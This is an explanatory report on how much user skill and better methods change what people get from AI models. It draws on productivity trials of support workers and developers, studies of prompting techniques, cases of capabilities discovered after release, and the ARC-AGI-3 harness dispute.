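The phrase added 14 points for Llama but only about 2 for the other two models, which tended to write out their steps anyway. Worked examples lowered the specialised model's score by about 10 points. Examples that each model had written itself did not cause this drop, and Mathstral scored up to 85.5% with them. Pushkin and colleagues argue that ordinary examples distract a model that already reasons well, because it has to imitate someone else's style while solving the problem.

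Not every family of models has changed in this way. In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) tested five prompting techniques on 218 programming tasks, using an older and a newer model from each of three families. Structured prompts helped the newer GPT model less than the older one, and sometimes made its work worse, but the newer Qwen model still benefited substantially from examples. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped the newer Mistral model less, though its far larger size may explain the change better than its age.

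None of these three studies tested a leading model from 2026. The newest GPT model in any of them is GPT-4o, and the mathematics study used only small models. Wording can still matter a great deal for recent models, as the car-wash tests on Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed, but reminders to reason should matter less as developers train models to reason unprompted. A model can't learn from training when the bookkeeper's client changed his accounting year, so she has to supply the date or use a product that can look it up in his records.

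### When novices gain the most

A product that gathers the context itself can help people with little skill. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a large company that sells business software. The company gave some of them an assistant based on GPT-3, mostly between autumn 2020 and winter 2021. The assistant followed their chats with customers and suggested replies, which they could use, edit or ignore.

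In a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, access to an AI assistant raised the number of problems customer support workers solved per hour by 15% on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth didn't speed up significantly and solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems. New workers with the assistant did as well after two months as workers without it did after more than six. The 2023 version of the study reported slightly lower gains of 14% on average and 34% for novice and low-skilled workers.

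Managers decided who got the assistant and when, so the main comparison isn't a randomised experiment. The researchers allowed for differences between individual workers and for their time in the job. A small pilot, in which the company randomly gave the assistant to about half of some 50 workers, had similar results.

Unlike the chatbots in the medical trial, the assistant read the customer's messages directly, so workers didn't have to write prompts. Its developer had also trained it on past chats from the same business, giving extra weight to those handled by top performers. Its suggestions therefore gave novices their best colleagues' methods but mostly repeated what the best workers already did. The assistant also made no suggestion when it had too little data on a topic, so workers had fewer bad answers to recognise.

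The support workers were also better able to judge the model's suggestions, because they had some training in the product and could see how a customer reacted to a suggested reply. The participants in the medical trial had to decide for themselves what to tell the model and which of its suggestions to believe, then gave their answer without learning whether it was right.

"Novice" here means someone new to or weak at customer support, whether or not they are good at using AI, so the study doesn't show that skill with AI is unimportant. Workers who followed few of the suggestions in their first month gained about 10%, while those who followed the most gained close to 25%. Some of that difference may be because people followed the suggestions more when their work suited the assistant.

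Workers may also have learned from following the assistant's suggestions. When technical faults shut it down, workers who had followed it closely still handled chats faster than they had before using it, while those who had often ignored it did not. Faults were rare, so these estimates are rough, but they suggest that some of the novices' gains were lasting skill.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a possible downside for the best workers, who followed more suggestions over time even though the quality of their chats fell slightly. A ready-made reply that is good enough can discourage someone from writing a better one. If these workers write fewer original replies, later versions of the assistant will also have less to learn from.

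Skill gaps are therefore most likely to shrink when a product does the parts of the job that novices do badly and when the best workers have little room to improve. Jahani and colleagues' formula builds in the second condition by capping quality at 1, much as a support worker can't do better than solve the customer's problem. Many kinds of work have no such ceiling. A programmer who gets more from a model, for example, can take on a larger project. If results were θsx and each user put in one unit of effort, the upgrade in the earlier example would widen the gap between the two users from 0.15 to 0.25.

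## Are the gains that skilled users report real?

The programmer whose agent repaired his code in forty minutes might say it saved him an afternoon, but that is a guess, because he never did the same repair by hand. Researchers can get a better estimate by randomly assigning which jobs people do with AI and which they do without it. In the best-known experiment of this kind, AI made experienced programmers slower, though they believed it had made them faster.

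### METR's two trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with 16 developers, using the AI tools available from February to June 2025. The developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on these projects for five years on average. They completed 246 tasks, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

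Jobs took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed AI had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine learning researchers forecast even larger reductions. The table applies these percentages to a job that takes an hour without AI.

| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 37 minutes |
| Machine learning researchers' forecast | 37 minutes |
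| Developers' forecast | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 48 minutes |
| Measured | 71 minutes |

With so few participants, the slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. Even a 2% slowdown is far from the time saving the developers thought they had made.

Their forecasts of how long each job would take matched the actual times fairly well, with correlations of about 0.6, but they misjudged the difference that AI made. That difference is hard to learn from experience because nobody does the same job twice. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, and easier work may feel faster.

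Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI, and reading its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its work.

The developers were skilled programmers but may not have been skilled users of AI, since only seven of the 16 had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among those seven, and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, but the groups were too small to show whether experience with AI helps. The setting was also hard for AI. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, with high standards and many unwritten rules, and the developers already knew the code well. Becker and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to small new projects or unfamiliar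 code.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include no effect.

METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back jobs they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One said they avoided jobs that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

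An invented example shows how much this could matter. A developer has ten jobs that each take an hour by hand. AI cuts the time by 5% on six of them and by 50% on the other four, an average of 23%. If she keeps those four out of the trial, it will measure a gain of only 5%.

This argument assumes that developers can tell which jobs AI speeds up, but in the first trial they couldn't tell whether it had sped them up at all. Extreme cases are easier to pick out, so the argument probably holds to some extent. But people may also dislike working without AI because AI makes the work more pleasant. METR calls its data "very weak evidence" about the size of any improvement since early 2025.

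Agents also made time harder to measure. If a developer runs two agents at once for an hour, she may finish two jobs but record an hour for each.

TBS Graduates' *The rise of AI-dependent developers could create a bigger problem* reports that in a later METR survey, from May 2026, technical employees said AI had made them roughly twice as valuable to their organisations. After the first trial, it would be unwise to take such answers at face value, or the Dutch doctor's estimate that ChatGPT saves her a third of her time.

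### More code, but how much more software?

Larger studies have found gains in the amount of work developers finish. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) combined three experiments in which companies gave randomly chosen developers a tool that suggests code. Across 4,867 developers, those who used the tool completed about 26% more tasks, with a plausible range of roughly 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained more. However, developers can complete more tasks by splitting the same work into smaller pieces, a problem that METR's method avoids.

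He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a company where such splitting was a real worry. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (batches of changes that a developer proposes to add to a program). By the end of the study, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025, excluding people who were active for fewer than three months.

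The rise seems to reflect real work. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, but it would have shrunk if developers had only split the same work into more pull requests. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But AI wasn't responsible for the whole doubling. He and colleagues compared each developer's change in output with that of colleagues in the same months, and estimated that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two other methods, which compare developers who had started using AI only with those who hadn't yet, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with use.

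They also regard the company as a near-ideal case. It set no limit on AI spending, and its bill for Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code projects started since 2022. In older projects, output rose by 12%, which may have been due to chance. This weaker result fits METR's finding of a slowdown on mature projects.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the work further, from lines of code to published software. It used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, to compare people who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. A commit is a set of changes a developer saves together, and a release is a version published for others to use.

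| Increase in | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone | All three added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

The often-quoted 180% rise in commits is the sum of effects that Demirer and colleagues estimated for different groups of developers in different years, so nobody has observed one group improving that much. The 30% rise in releases leaves out agents working alone, which can't publish a release themselves. It is therefore fairest to compare that 30% with the roughly 140% rise in commits from the other two kinds of tool, which is still nearly five times as large.

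Some of the growth in users' gains over time probably comes from better models rather than growing expertise. In He and colleagues' study of one company, developers' output kept rising for nine months after they started using AI. They may have been getting more skilled, but the models were improving too, and the researchers couldn't separate the two effects. Demirer and colleagues looked at people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. These users' gains levelled off for some months, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Early users of autocomplete, whose model didn't change during the study, showed no such growth.

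AI can also write a large share of code while increasing output by much less. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI writes 29% of new Python functions (small units of code) in the United States, and that this increases online code contributions by 3.6%.

### Review, integration and demand

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a formula in which each stage of production needs both the output of the stage before it and some human work. If everything starts at 1, the standard version of this formula with their estimates is

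Y = 1/∛(0.75/X³ + 0.25/H³)

where X is the output of the earlier stage, H is the human work at this stage and Y is what comes out. If AI doubles X and the human work stays the same, Y rises by 43%. However large X becomes, Y can't rise by more than 59%, because the human part holds it back.

Autocomplete raised the number of lines by 228%. Applying the formula to that gain five times, once for each later stage, gives a 9% rise in releases, close to the 10% the researchers measured. They chose the numbers in the formula to fit the autocomplete results, so this match isn't independent support for the theory. Agents did better than the formula predicts at several of the middle stages, which suggests AI is starting to take over some of the later work too.

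Much of the human work is review. Another developer normally reads a pull request before it becomes part of the main program. At He and colleagues' company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company mostly coped by having software review them. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

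The company therefore kept its gain partly by checking less. The share of changes that developers had to undo didn't rise, so quality didn't suddenly fall, but this measure misses faults that nobody has found yet. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites more worrying figures from Faros AI, a company that collects data on software teams. Among 22,000 developers, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than output. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that on open-source projects, 79% of the accepted pull requests that people had written with AI got no review or comment from anyone else.

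After changes are approved, someone still has to combine them, test the whole program, fix any conflicts and decide when it is ready to publish. A team with ten half-finished features instead of five has written more code but may not publish anything sooner. In the MIT Sloan article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood quotes Demirer as saying that some of the bottlenecks are technical tasks that AI isn't good at. Demirer suggests smaller teams and more people working on the later stages.

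Finally, people have to want the software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But Demirer and colleagues found that the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months was flat or falling in all three stores with usable data. They measured use by downloads for Android apps and Chrome extensions, and by the number of ratings for iPhone apps. The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more time and attention to give them, but the data don't show which.

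The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues take this as evidence that the extra apps aren't reaching people who would prefer them to existing ones. That conclusion seems a little strong, because even if the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number of such apps rises if the total grows by more than half. App stores also leave out software that companies write for themselves, which can be worth a lot even if only one person uses it.

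### The Bun port

Some individual results are far larger than these averages. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, described how he had used AI to port it, or rewrite it for a different language or system. The port came to 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. Reading that code at one line every two seconds would take almost 300 hours, which is more than the 264 hours in 11 days.

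The finished port is better evidence than a feeling of having worked faster, because other people can run and inspect it. One person probably couldn't have written so much by hand in the time, so the gain on this job was almost certainly large. This shows that a skilled user can sometimes get an enormous amount of work out of current tools.

It doesn't show how often skilled users manage this. People are more likely to write about a port that succeeded than about one they abandoned after a week, and nobody knows how many have tried. Sumner also knew the program better than almost anyone. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so he had a commercial interest in AI coding and probably easier access to it than most people.

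Porting also suits AI unusually well because the old version shows what the new one should do, so a computer can run both and compare the results. This comparison matters because nobody could have read every line in time. METR's developers also knew their programs well, but they used older tools and mostly added features and made repairs, with no finished version to copy. Lines of code also rose more than any other measure in Demirer and colleagues' study and were the weakest indicator of what reached users. A fuller test of the port would count the faults that turn up over the following year and the time people spend fixing them.

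### Short tasks and the cost of checking

Someone who ports a program can spread the effort of prompting and checking over days of work, but many people ask chatbots for things they could do themselves in a minute or two. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested such tasks in three experiments with a total sample of 2,691. The 24 tasks included finding a spelling mistake, adding up numbers and writing a thank-you message, and each took less than five minutes without the chatbot. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o.

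The main experiment randomly assigned 1,001 people to do the tasks either with the chatbot or alone. A separate sample of 600 people made predictions, including how long the tasks would take with and without AI.

| | Without AI | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Measured | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Measured, easier tasks only | 60.2 seconds | 70.2 seconds | −10.0 seconds |

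The measured saving of 7.5 seconds could have been due to chance. People predicted quite accurately how long they would take alone, but they expected working with the chatbot to take half as long as it did. Writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average, and reading and dealing with the reply took 37.6. These steps took up nearly all the time, so a faster model would have saved little.

Using the chatbot didn't correct the mistake. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues had some people do two tasks with AI and others do two alone, then let everyone choose whether to use AI for two easy tasks. Those who had already used AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. A regular user's confidence may therefore come partly from habit.

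AI did help the participants in ways other than saving time. In the main experiment, those who used it rated their mental effort at 1.74 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.36 for those who worked alone. The researchers rejected 2.3% of the AI users' answers as wrong or careless, compared with 4.7% for the others. The tasks were artificial, since few people would open a chatbot to add 27 and 56, though participants in the first experiment used AI for 38% of the easier tasks when they had a choice.

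These people could usually tell at a glance whether a reply was right. Checking takes longer when the user doesn't know the answer and a mistake would matter. If a failed attempt means doing the job by hand after all, AI saves time on average only when

qt > p + c

where q is the chance that the reply is usable, t is the time the job takes by hand, p is the time to write the prompt and c is the time to read and check the reply. With Yu and colleagues' averages, p + c is about 86 seconds. Even a model that was always right would then save no time on a one-minute job, and one that was right 90% of the time would save time only on jobs longer than about 96 seconds.

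The earlier example of the bookkeeper assumed that each try took her 10 minutes and each success saved her 20. Suppose instead that she can look up a tax rule herself in 12 minutes, and that each try takes one minute to write the question and nine to check the answer against official guidance. If the model is right 80% of the time, it saves her an average of 9.6 minutes for every 10 she spends on it. She would be slightly faster without it, however many such questions she had.

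She could save a lot of time by not checking, but then one answer in five would be wrong. Other jobs take less effort to check. She can judge a letter to a client by reading it once, and the programmer can let his tests run while he does something else. But if she mostly wants short answers from a chatbot and has to verify them, she could use a good model competently and still be right that it saves her almost no time.

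## How are capabilities discovered after release?

The bookkeeper may be right that a chatbot saves her no time on short tax questions, but that could change without a new model if someone finds a better way to use the old one. Such discoveries usually reach ordinary users in four steps. First, someone gets a model to do something nobody knew it could do. Other people then reproduce the result. Next, someone turns it into a recipe that works even for people who don't understand it. Finally, developers build the recipe into a product, which is when most users first notice the change.

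### Step-by-step reasoning

The technique of getting a model to reason one step at a time went through all four steps in about five years. According to *NN Inner Monologue*, an online survey of the technique, users found it in July 2020, a month or two after GPT-3 appeared. Some were using OpenAI's API and others were playing AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3. GPT-3 failed most multiplication problems when users asked only for the answer, but they could get it to solve them by writing a fictional conversation in which a character worked through the problem.

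A likely reason is that mistakes accumulate over a long problem. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 90% to 99% raises its chance of getting five steps in a row right from 59% to 95%. Writing the steps out makes each one easier and lets the model use its own text as working memory. The probable reason models didn't do this unprompted, according to the survey, is that people rarely show their working in the text models learn from.

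Reproducing these early results was hard. *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, an early LessWrong post, describes getting GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by splitting the job between separate AI Dungeon sessions, and almost giving up several times. One reader pasted in the opening prompt and got a much less useful answer. Another warned that the most popular examples would be those in which the human's work was least visible. At that stage it was reasonable to doubt how much the model had contributed.

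Researchers then rediscovered the technique more than once. The chain-of-thought paper, by Wei and colleagues, put examples with written-out reasoning into the prompt. It came out 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, as Matuschak noted, but some users had known about the technique for most of that time.

In May 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues described a much simpler method in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They replaced the worked examples with the phrase "Let's think step by step", let the model write out its reasoning, then gave that text back to it and asked for the final answer. Their main tests used a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

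| Test | Asked directly | With the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic problems with several steps) | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| GSM8K (harder school mathematics problems) | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Joining the last letters of four words | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 68.8% | 64.6% |

They also compared 16 phrases on MultiArith. "Let's think" scored 57.5%, while "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%, about the same as using no phrase. "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", which other researchers had published in 2021, scored 72.2%. Most of the technique had therefore already been published, but the researchers who devised it hadn't measured it on a range of tasks.

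The phrase did little for small models, so someone who had tried it on one of those would have been right to call it useless. One of the gains was also misleading. On StrategyQA, a test of everyday reasoning, the phrase appeared to raise the score from 12.7% to 54.8%. But the model scored 54.3% without the phrase when Kojima and colleagues changed only how they asked for the final answer. On MultiArith, the same change raised the score without the phrase only to 22.7%, so most of the gain there did come from the phrase.

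Developers then built the technique into their models. By 2023 it was standard to train models on text that included such reasoning, according to *NN Inner Monologue*. Specially trained reasoning models were still new in 2024, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). Many ChatGPT users first used a reasoning model when GPT-5 was released in August 2025.

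### Other discoveries

Other capabilities came to light much faster, and in some cases the main cause was a better model.

| Case | Delay after release | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | at least six months after related models became available | the product and some of the training |
| Chess with GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | four days at most | the user's prompt and choice of model |
| Finding where a photo was taken with o3 | about a day | the model |
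| An open mathematical problem with GPT-5.6 Sol | not stated | probably the model, and the user's choice of problem |
| Coding agents in late 2025 | about a month at most | mainly the model |

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was partly a discovery about how people would use a chat window. Developers could already use related models through OpenAI's API, and Kojima and colleagues had run most of their tests on one in April and May that year. ChatGPT made this kind of model free and easy to use, but OpenAI had also trained it further for conversation, so it is hard to say how much of its success was due to the chat window. Most of its first users had probably never tried the older models, so abilities that developers had known about for months were new to them.

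Discovering how well ChatGPT could play chess depended on knowing how to prompt it. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* describes popular videos in which ChatGPT makes illegal moves, but argues that it could play at a rating of around 1000 with the right prompt. According to a note added later, even this was too low, because GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model, could play at about 1800–2000, the level of a strong club player.

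OpenAI released that model on a Monday in September 2023, and people online soon found that it could play chess. By Friday, Nicholas Carlini, a machine learning researcher and casual chess player, had lost to it. Carlini explains in *Playing chess with large language models* (2023) that he gave the model what looked like the written record of a game between two champions and asked it to continue the text. To do so convincingly, it had to produce a plausible next move. It made at least a few thousand moves, none of them illegal, whereas GPT-4, which was stronger on most tasks, couldn't finish a game against him without making a few illegal moves.

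The ability was closely tied to this format. When Carlini presented the same positions as the result of bizarre but legal moves, the model did only half as well on chess puzzles. He suggests it may have been imitating weak players or lost track of the board. It also answered a well-known joke opening with the same terrible move, presumably because people often reply that way in games with that opening.

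Some people at OpenAI may have been less surprised, because the company had included chess games in GPT-4's training data, and only games by players rated 1800 or above (Willison, 2024). Willison also describes later experiments in which a model played much better when it was given three examples and told to repeat all the earlier moves before choosing the next.

A prompt got credit for a model's own ability to work out where photos were taken. In April 2025 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that o3, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, had identified a California beach from a photo of sand, sea and a kite. She had also built up a very long prompt by asking o3, after each mistake, how it could have avoided it. BGR's *ChatGPT can now guess where a photo was taken* (2025) reported the ability as a trend on 17 April, the day after o3's release, although Goedecke writes in *The famous o3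 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work* that nobody had noticed it in the two weeks since the release.

Other people tried to rule out cheating. In Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, the blogger Scott Alexander used mostly private photos, removed the hidden location data and flipped the images. With Piper's prompt, o3 correctly placed a picture of rocks in Nepal and was about 110 miles off on a featureless plain in the American Southwest, but it placed a Michigan lawn in the Pacific Northwest. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, a reader reports that o3 identified the exact resort in Costa Rica after a follow-up question but placed his picture of Buffalo, New York, in Wales. Willison (2025) reports that o3 narrowly beat a strong human player over five rounds.

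A simple prompt was enough to get o3 to guess a photo's location. Willison's whole request in *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining* (2025) was "Guess where this photo was taken". Goedecke later tested o3 on 200 photos with a basic prompt and with Piper's prompt.

| Model and prompt | Median error | Within 100 km |
|---|---|---|
| o3, basic prompt | 83 km | 109 of 200 |
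| o3, Piper's prompt | 102 km | 99 of 200 |
| GPT-5.4, basic prompt | 163 km | 74 of 200 |
| GPT-5.5, basic prompt | 157 km | 77 of 200 |

The difference between the two prompts could easily be chance, so the test doesn't show that Piper's was worse, but it does make a large benefit unlikely. Goedecke spent about $15 and six hours on the test, but he ran it a year after the prompt became famous. His results also show that users can lose a capability between model generations, since both newer models did worse than o3.

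Open mathematical problems fit the four steps less well because one correct proof is enough. Other mathematicians have to check it, but the model doesn't have to produce it again. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture holds that every network that stays connected if any one link is removed has a collection of loops that together use each link exactly twice. OpenAI mentions this only in passing, without saying when the model did it, how much people helped or how many other problems they tried. The claim is therefore weak evidence of how often a mathematician would succeed with the same model.

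Karpathy, who changed his mind about coding agents, dated their improvement to December, soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November. Harnesses such as Claude Code already existed, so a better model seems the most likely cause. If so, users who were unimpressed in the autumn weren't overlooking a hidden ability, or at least not a large one.

Harnesses may still leave a lot of what models can do unused. In *Are we in a coding overhang*, a LessWrong discussion, one contributor describes how Claude Code wrote a correct plan, forgot to carry out part of it and then worked around the resulting fault. It fixed the mistake after he told it to reread the plan. Another contributor argues that simple tricks could improve harnesses a lot. For example, a harness could make the agent reread its plan automatically, so the user wouldn't need to know that rereading helps.

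### Why users find what testers miss

Sheer numbers help to explain why people found o3's skill with photos in a day. Suppose that someone who uses a model for a week has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a particular hidden capability. If everyone's tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n people finds it within w weeks is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^(nw)

| Who is looking | Chance that someone finds it |
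|---|---|
| 100 testers for four weeks | 0.4% |
| 1 million users for one week | 99.995% |

The million users would have an even chance of finding it within 12 hours, and about ten of them would find it in the first week. If the model had 1,000 capabilities this obscure, the testers would find about four and the users would probably find them all.

Real tries aren't independent, because people copy each other and ask for similar things. If the million users fell into groups of 100 whose members all tried the same things, they would count as only 10,000 independent users, and their chance of finding the capability in the first week would drop to about 10%. Testers are also more skilled than most users and can divide the work. If each tester were 100 times as likely as a user to find the capability, the team's chance would rise from 0.4% to 33%.

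Someone who finds a capability also has to recognise it and tell other people. If only one finder in ten did both, the public would have about a 63% chance of hearing about it in the first week. If a capability depends on a harness that nobody has built, even a million users may never find it. Still, the example shows why a competent search before release can miss a great deal.

### How much can better methods add?

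The improvements described so far are measured in different units, such as chess rating points and kilometres of error. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common measure, the compute-equivalent gain. They take a model trained with an amount of computing C and measure its score with an enhancement, such as a better prompt or a web browser. They then estimate C′, the computing needed to train a model that scores as well without the enhancement. The gain is C′/C.

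Suppose a web browser raises a model's score from 40% to 55%. If the model would need five times as much training to reach 55% without the browser, the browser's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| Giving a few solved examples | over 26 on one benchmark, lower on others | none | 5–50 times |
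| Training to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | over 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| An agent that can learn from its mistakes | over 10 on a programming benchmark | none | about 80 times |
| Training to follow instructions | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | about 0.3% | unchanged |

Most of the methods that Davidson and colleagues examined improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training computing would, and any extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original. They ran no experiments and relied on published results, so many of the figures are lower bounds. For instance, the model trained to use tools beat GPT-3 on some tests. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so on those tests, learning to use tools must have been equivalent to more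 than a 20-fold increase.

Very large gains can be misleading. If scores rise by s points whenever training increases tenfold, a method that adds g points has a gain of 10^(g/s), the factor by which training would have to increase to add as many points. With a 10-point improvement, the gain is 10 if s is 10, but more than 2,000 if s is 3. A huge figure may mean that the method is excellent or that more training would have done little for the task. Kojima and colleagues saw the second case in arithmetic, where larger models were barely better than small ones unless they wrote out their steps.

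The gains also can't simply be multiplied together, since two methods may correct the same mistakes. Not all of them come from hidden ability, because a model that receives more training may learn something new. Each gain applies only to certain tasks, whereas more computing power in the original training tends to help with many.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to ChatGPT. It describes InstructGPT, an earlier model that OpenAI had trained to do what people asked. The training greatly improved how well it followed instructions but did not change its results on many other tests. This suggests that much of the progress from GPT-3 to ChatGPT came from making existing abilities easier to use.

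### Two scores for the same model

A disagreement between OpenAI and ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI, shows how much a harness alone can matter. ARC Prize's benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

OpenAI complained in July 2026 that ARC Prize's standard harness was limiting its models' performance. The harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long records instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

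In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major model, on unpublished games and released two sets of results on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The best score was 99.9% with a second harness, which preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations.

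| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Second harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better in the second harness with no reasoning effort than in the standard one at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. On games it solved in both harnesses, Astra used about half as many tokens in the second.

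The two organisations disagree about which conditions make the better test. OpenAI says its settings match those in ChatGPT and Codex, so they show what people can get from the model in practice. At launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* described a score of 99.9% as reaching the benchmark's ceiling. ARC Prize defends its standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and because ARC Prize thinks a future AI with general, human-level abilities should be able to win under those conditions. ARC Prize now reports both scores and does not claim that Astra is such an AI.

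Some of the reporting compared scores from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people, including its own reporters, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness. That is still a huge improvement, but about 37 points of the gap in the more popular comparison come from the change of harness.

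The Next Web also reports that OpenAI revised five published figures after Astra's launch. Two Stanford researchers used the term "benchmaxxing" for re-running tests until the numbers improve, and Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel said scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch. Harnesses can also raise the scores of other companies' models. One built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level of ARC-AGI-3.

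The 62.7% score is better for comparing models, but the 99.9% score better shows what Astra can do, because the second harness left the model unchanged and any developer can use the same features. Neither score is a good guide to ordinary work, since the games have fixed rules and a clear end, as ARC Prize acknowledges. But a developer who builds a product on Astra without those features could easily get much weaker results on long tasks, and the product's users would probably blame the model.

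## How fast does skilled use spread, and what holds it back?

After developers build a better method into a product, people still have to adopt the product and change how they work. They have adopted chatbots very quickly. OpenAI said that ChatGPT passed 1 billion weekly users in August 2026 and 1.2 billion by late September, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. Working habits have changed much more slowly, and well-informed people disagree about the reason.

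### Many users, shallow use

In December, OpenAI repeated the figure of 1.2 billion weekly users and added that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). The 100 million includes both business and personal subscriptions, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Counted the same way, OpenAI had about 59 million paying users in February, out of about 900 million, so the paying share rose from about 6.5% to a little over 8%.

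Businesses have adopted AI more slowly. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of employers whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The figures below come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

| Two weeks ending | US employers that used AI |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 | 17.3% |
| 26 July 2026 | 21.8% |
| 4 October 2026 | 24.6% |
| 1 November 2026, after a change of wording | 25.0% |

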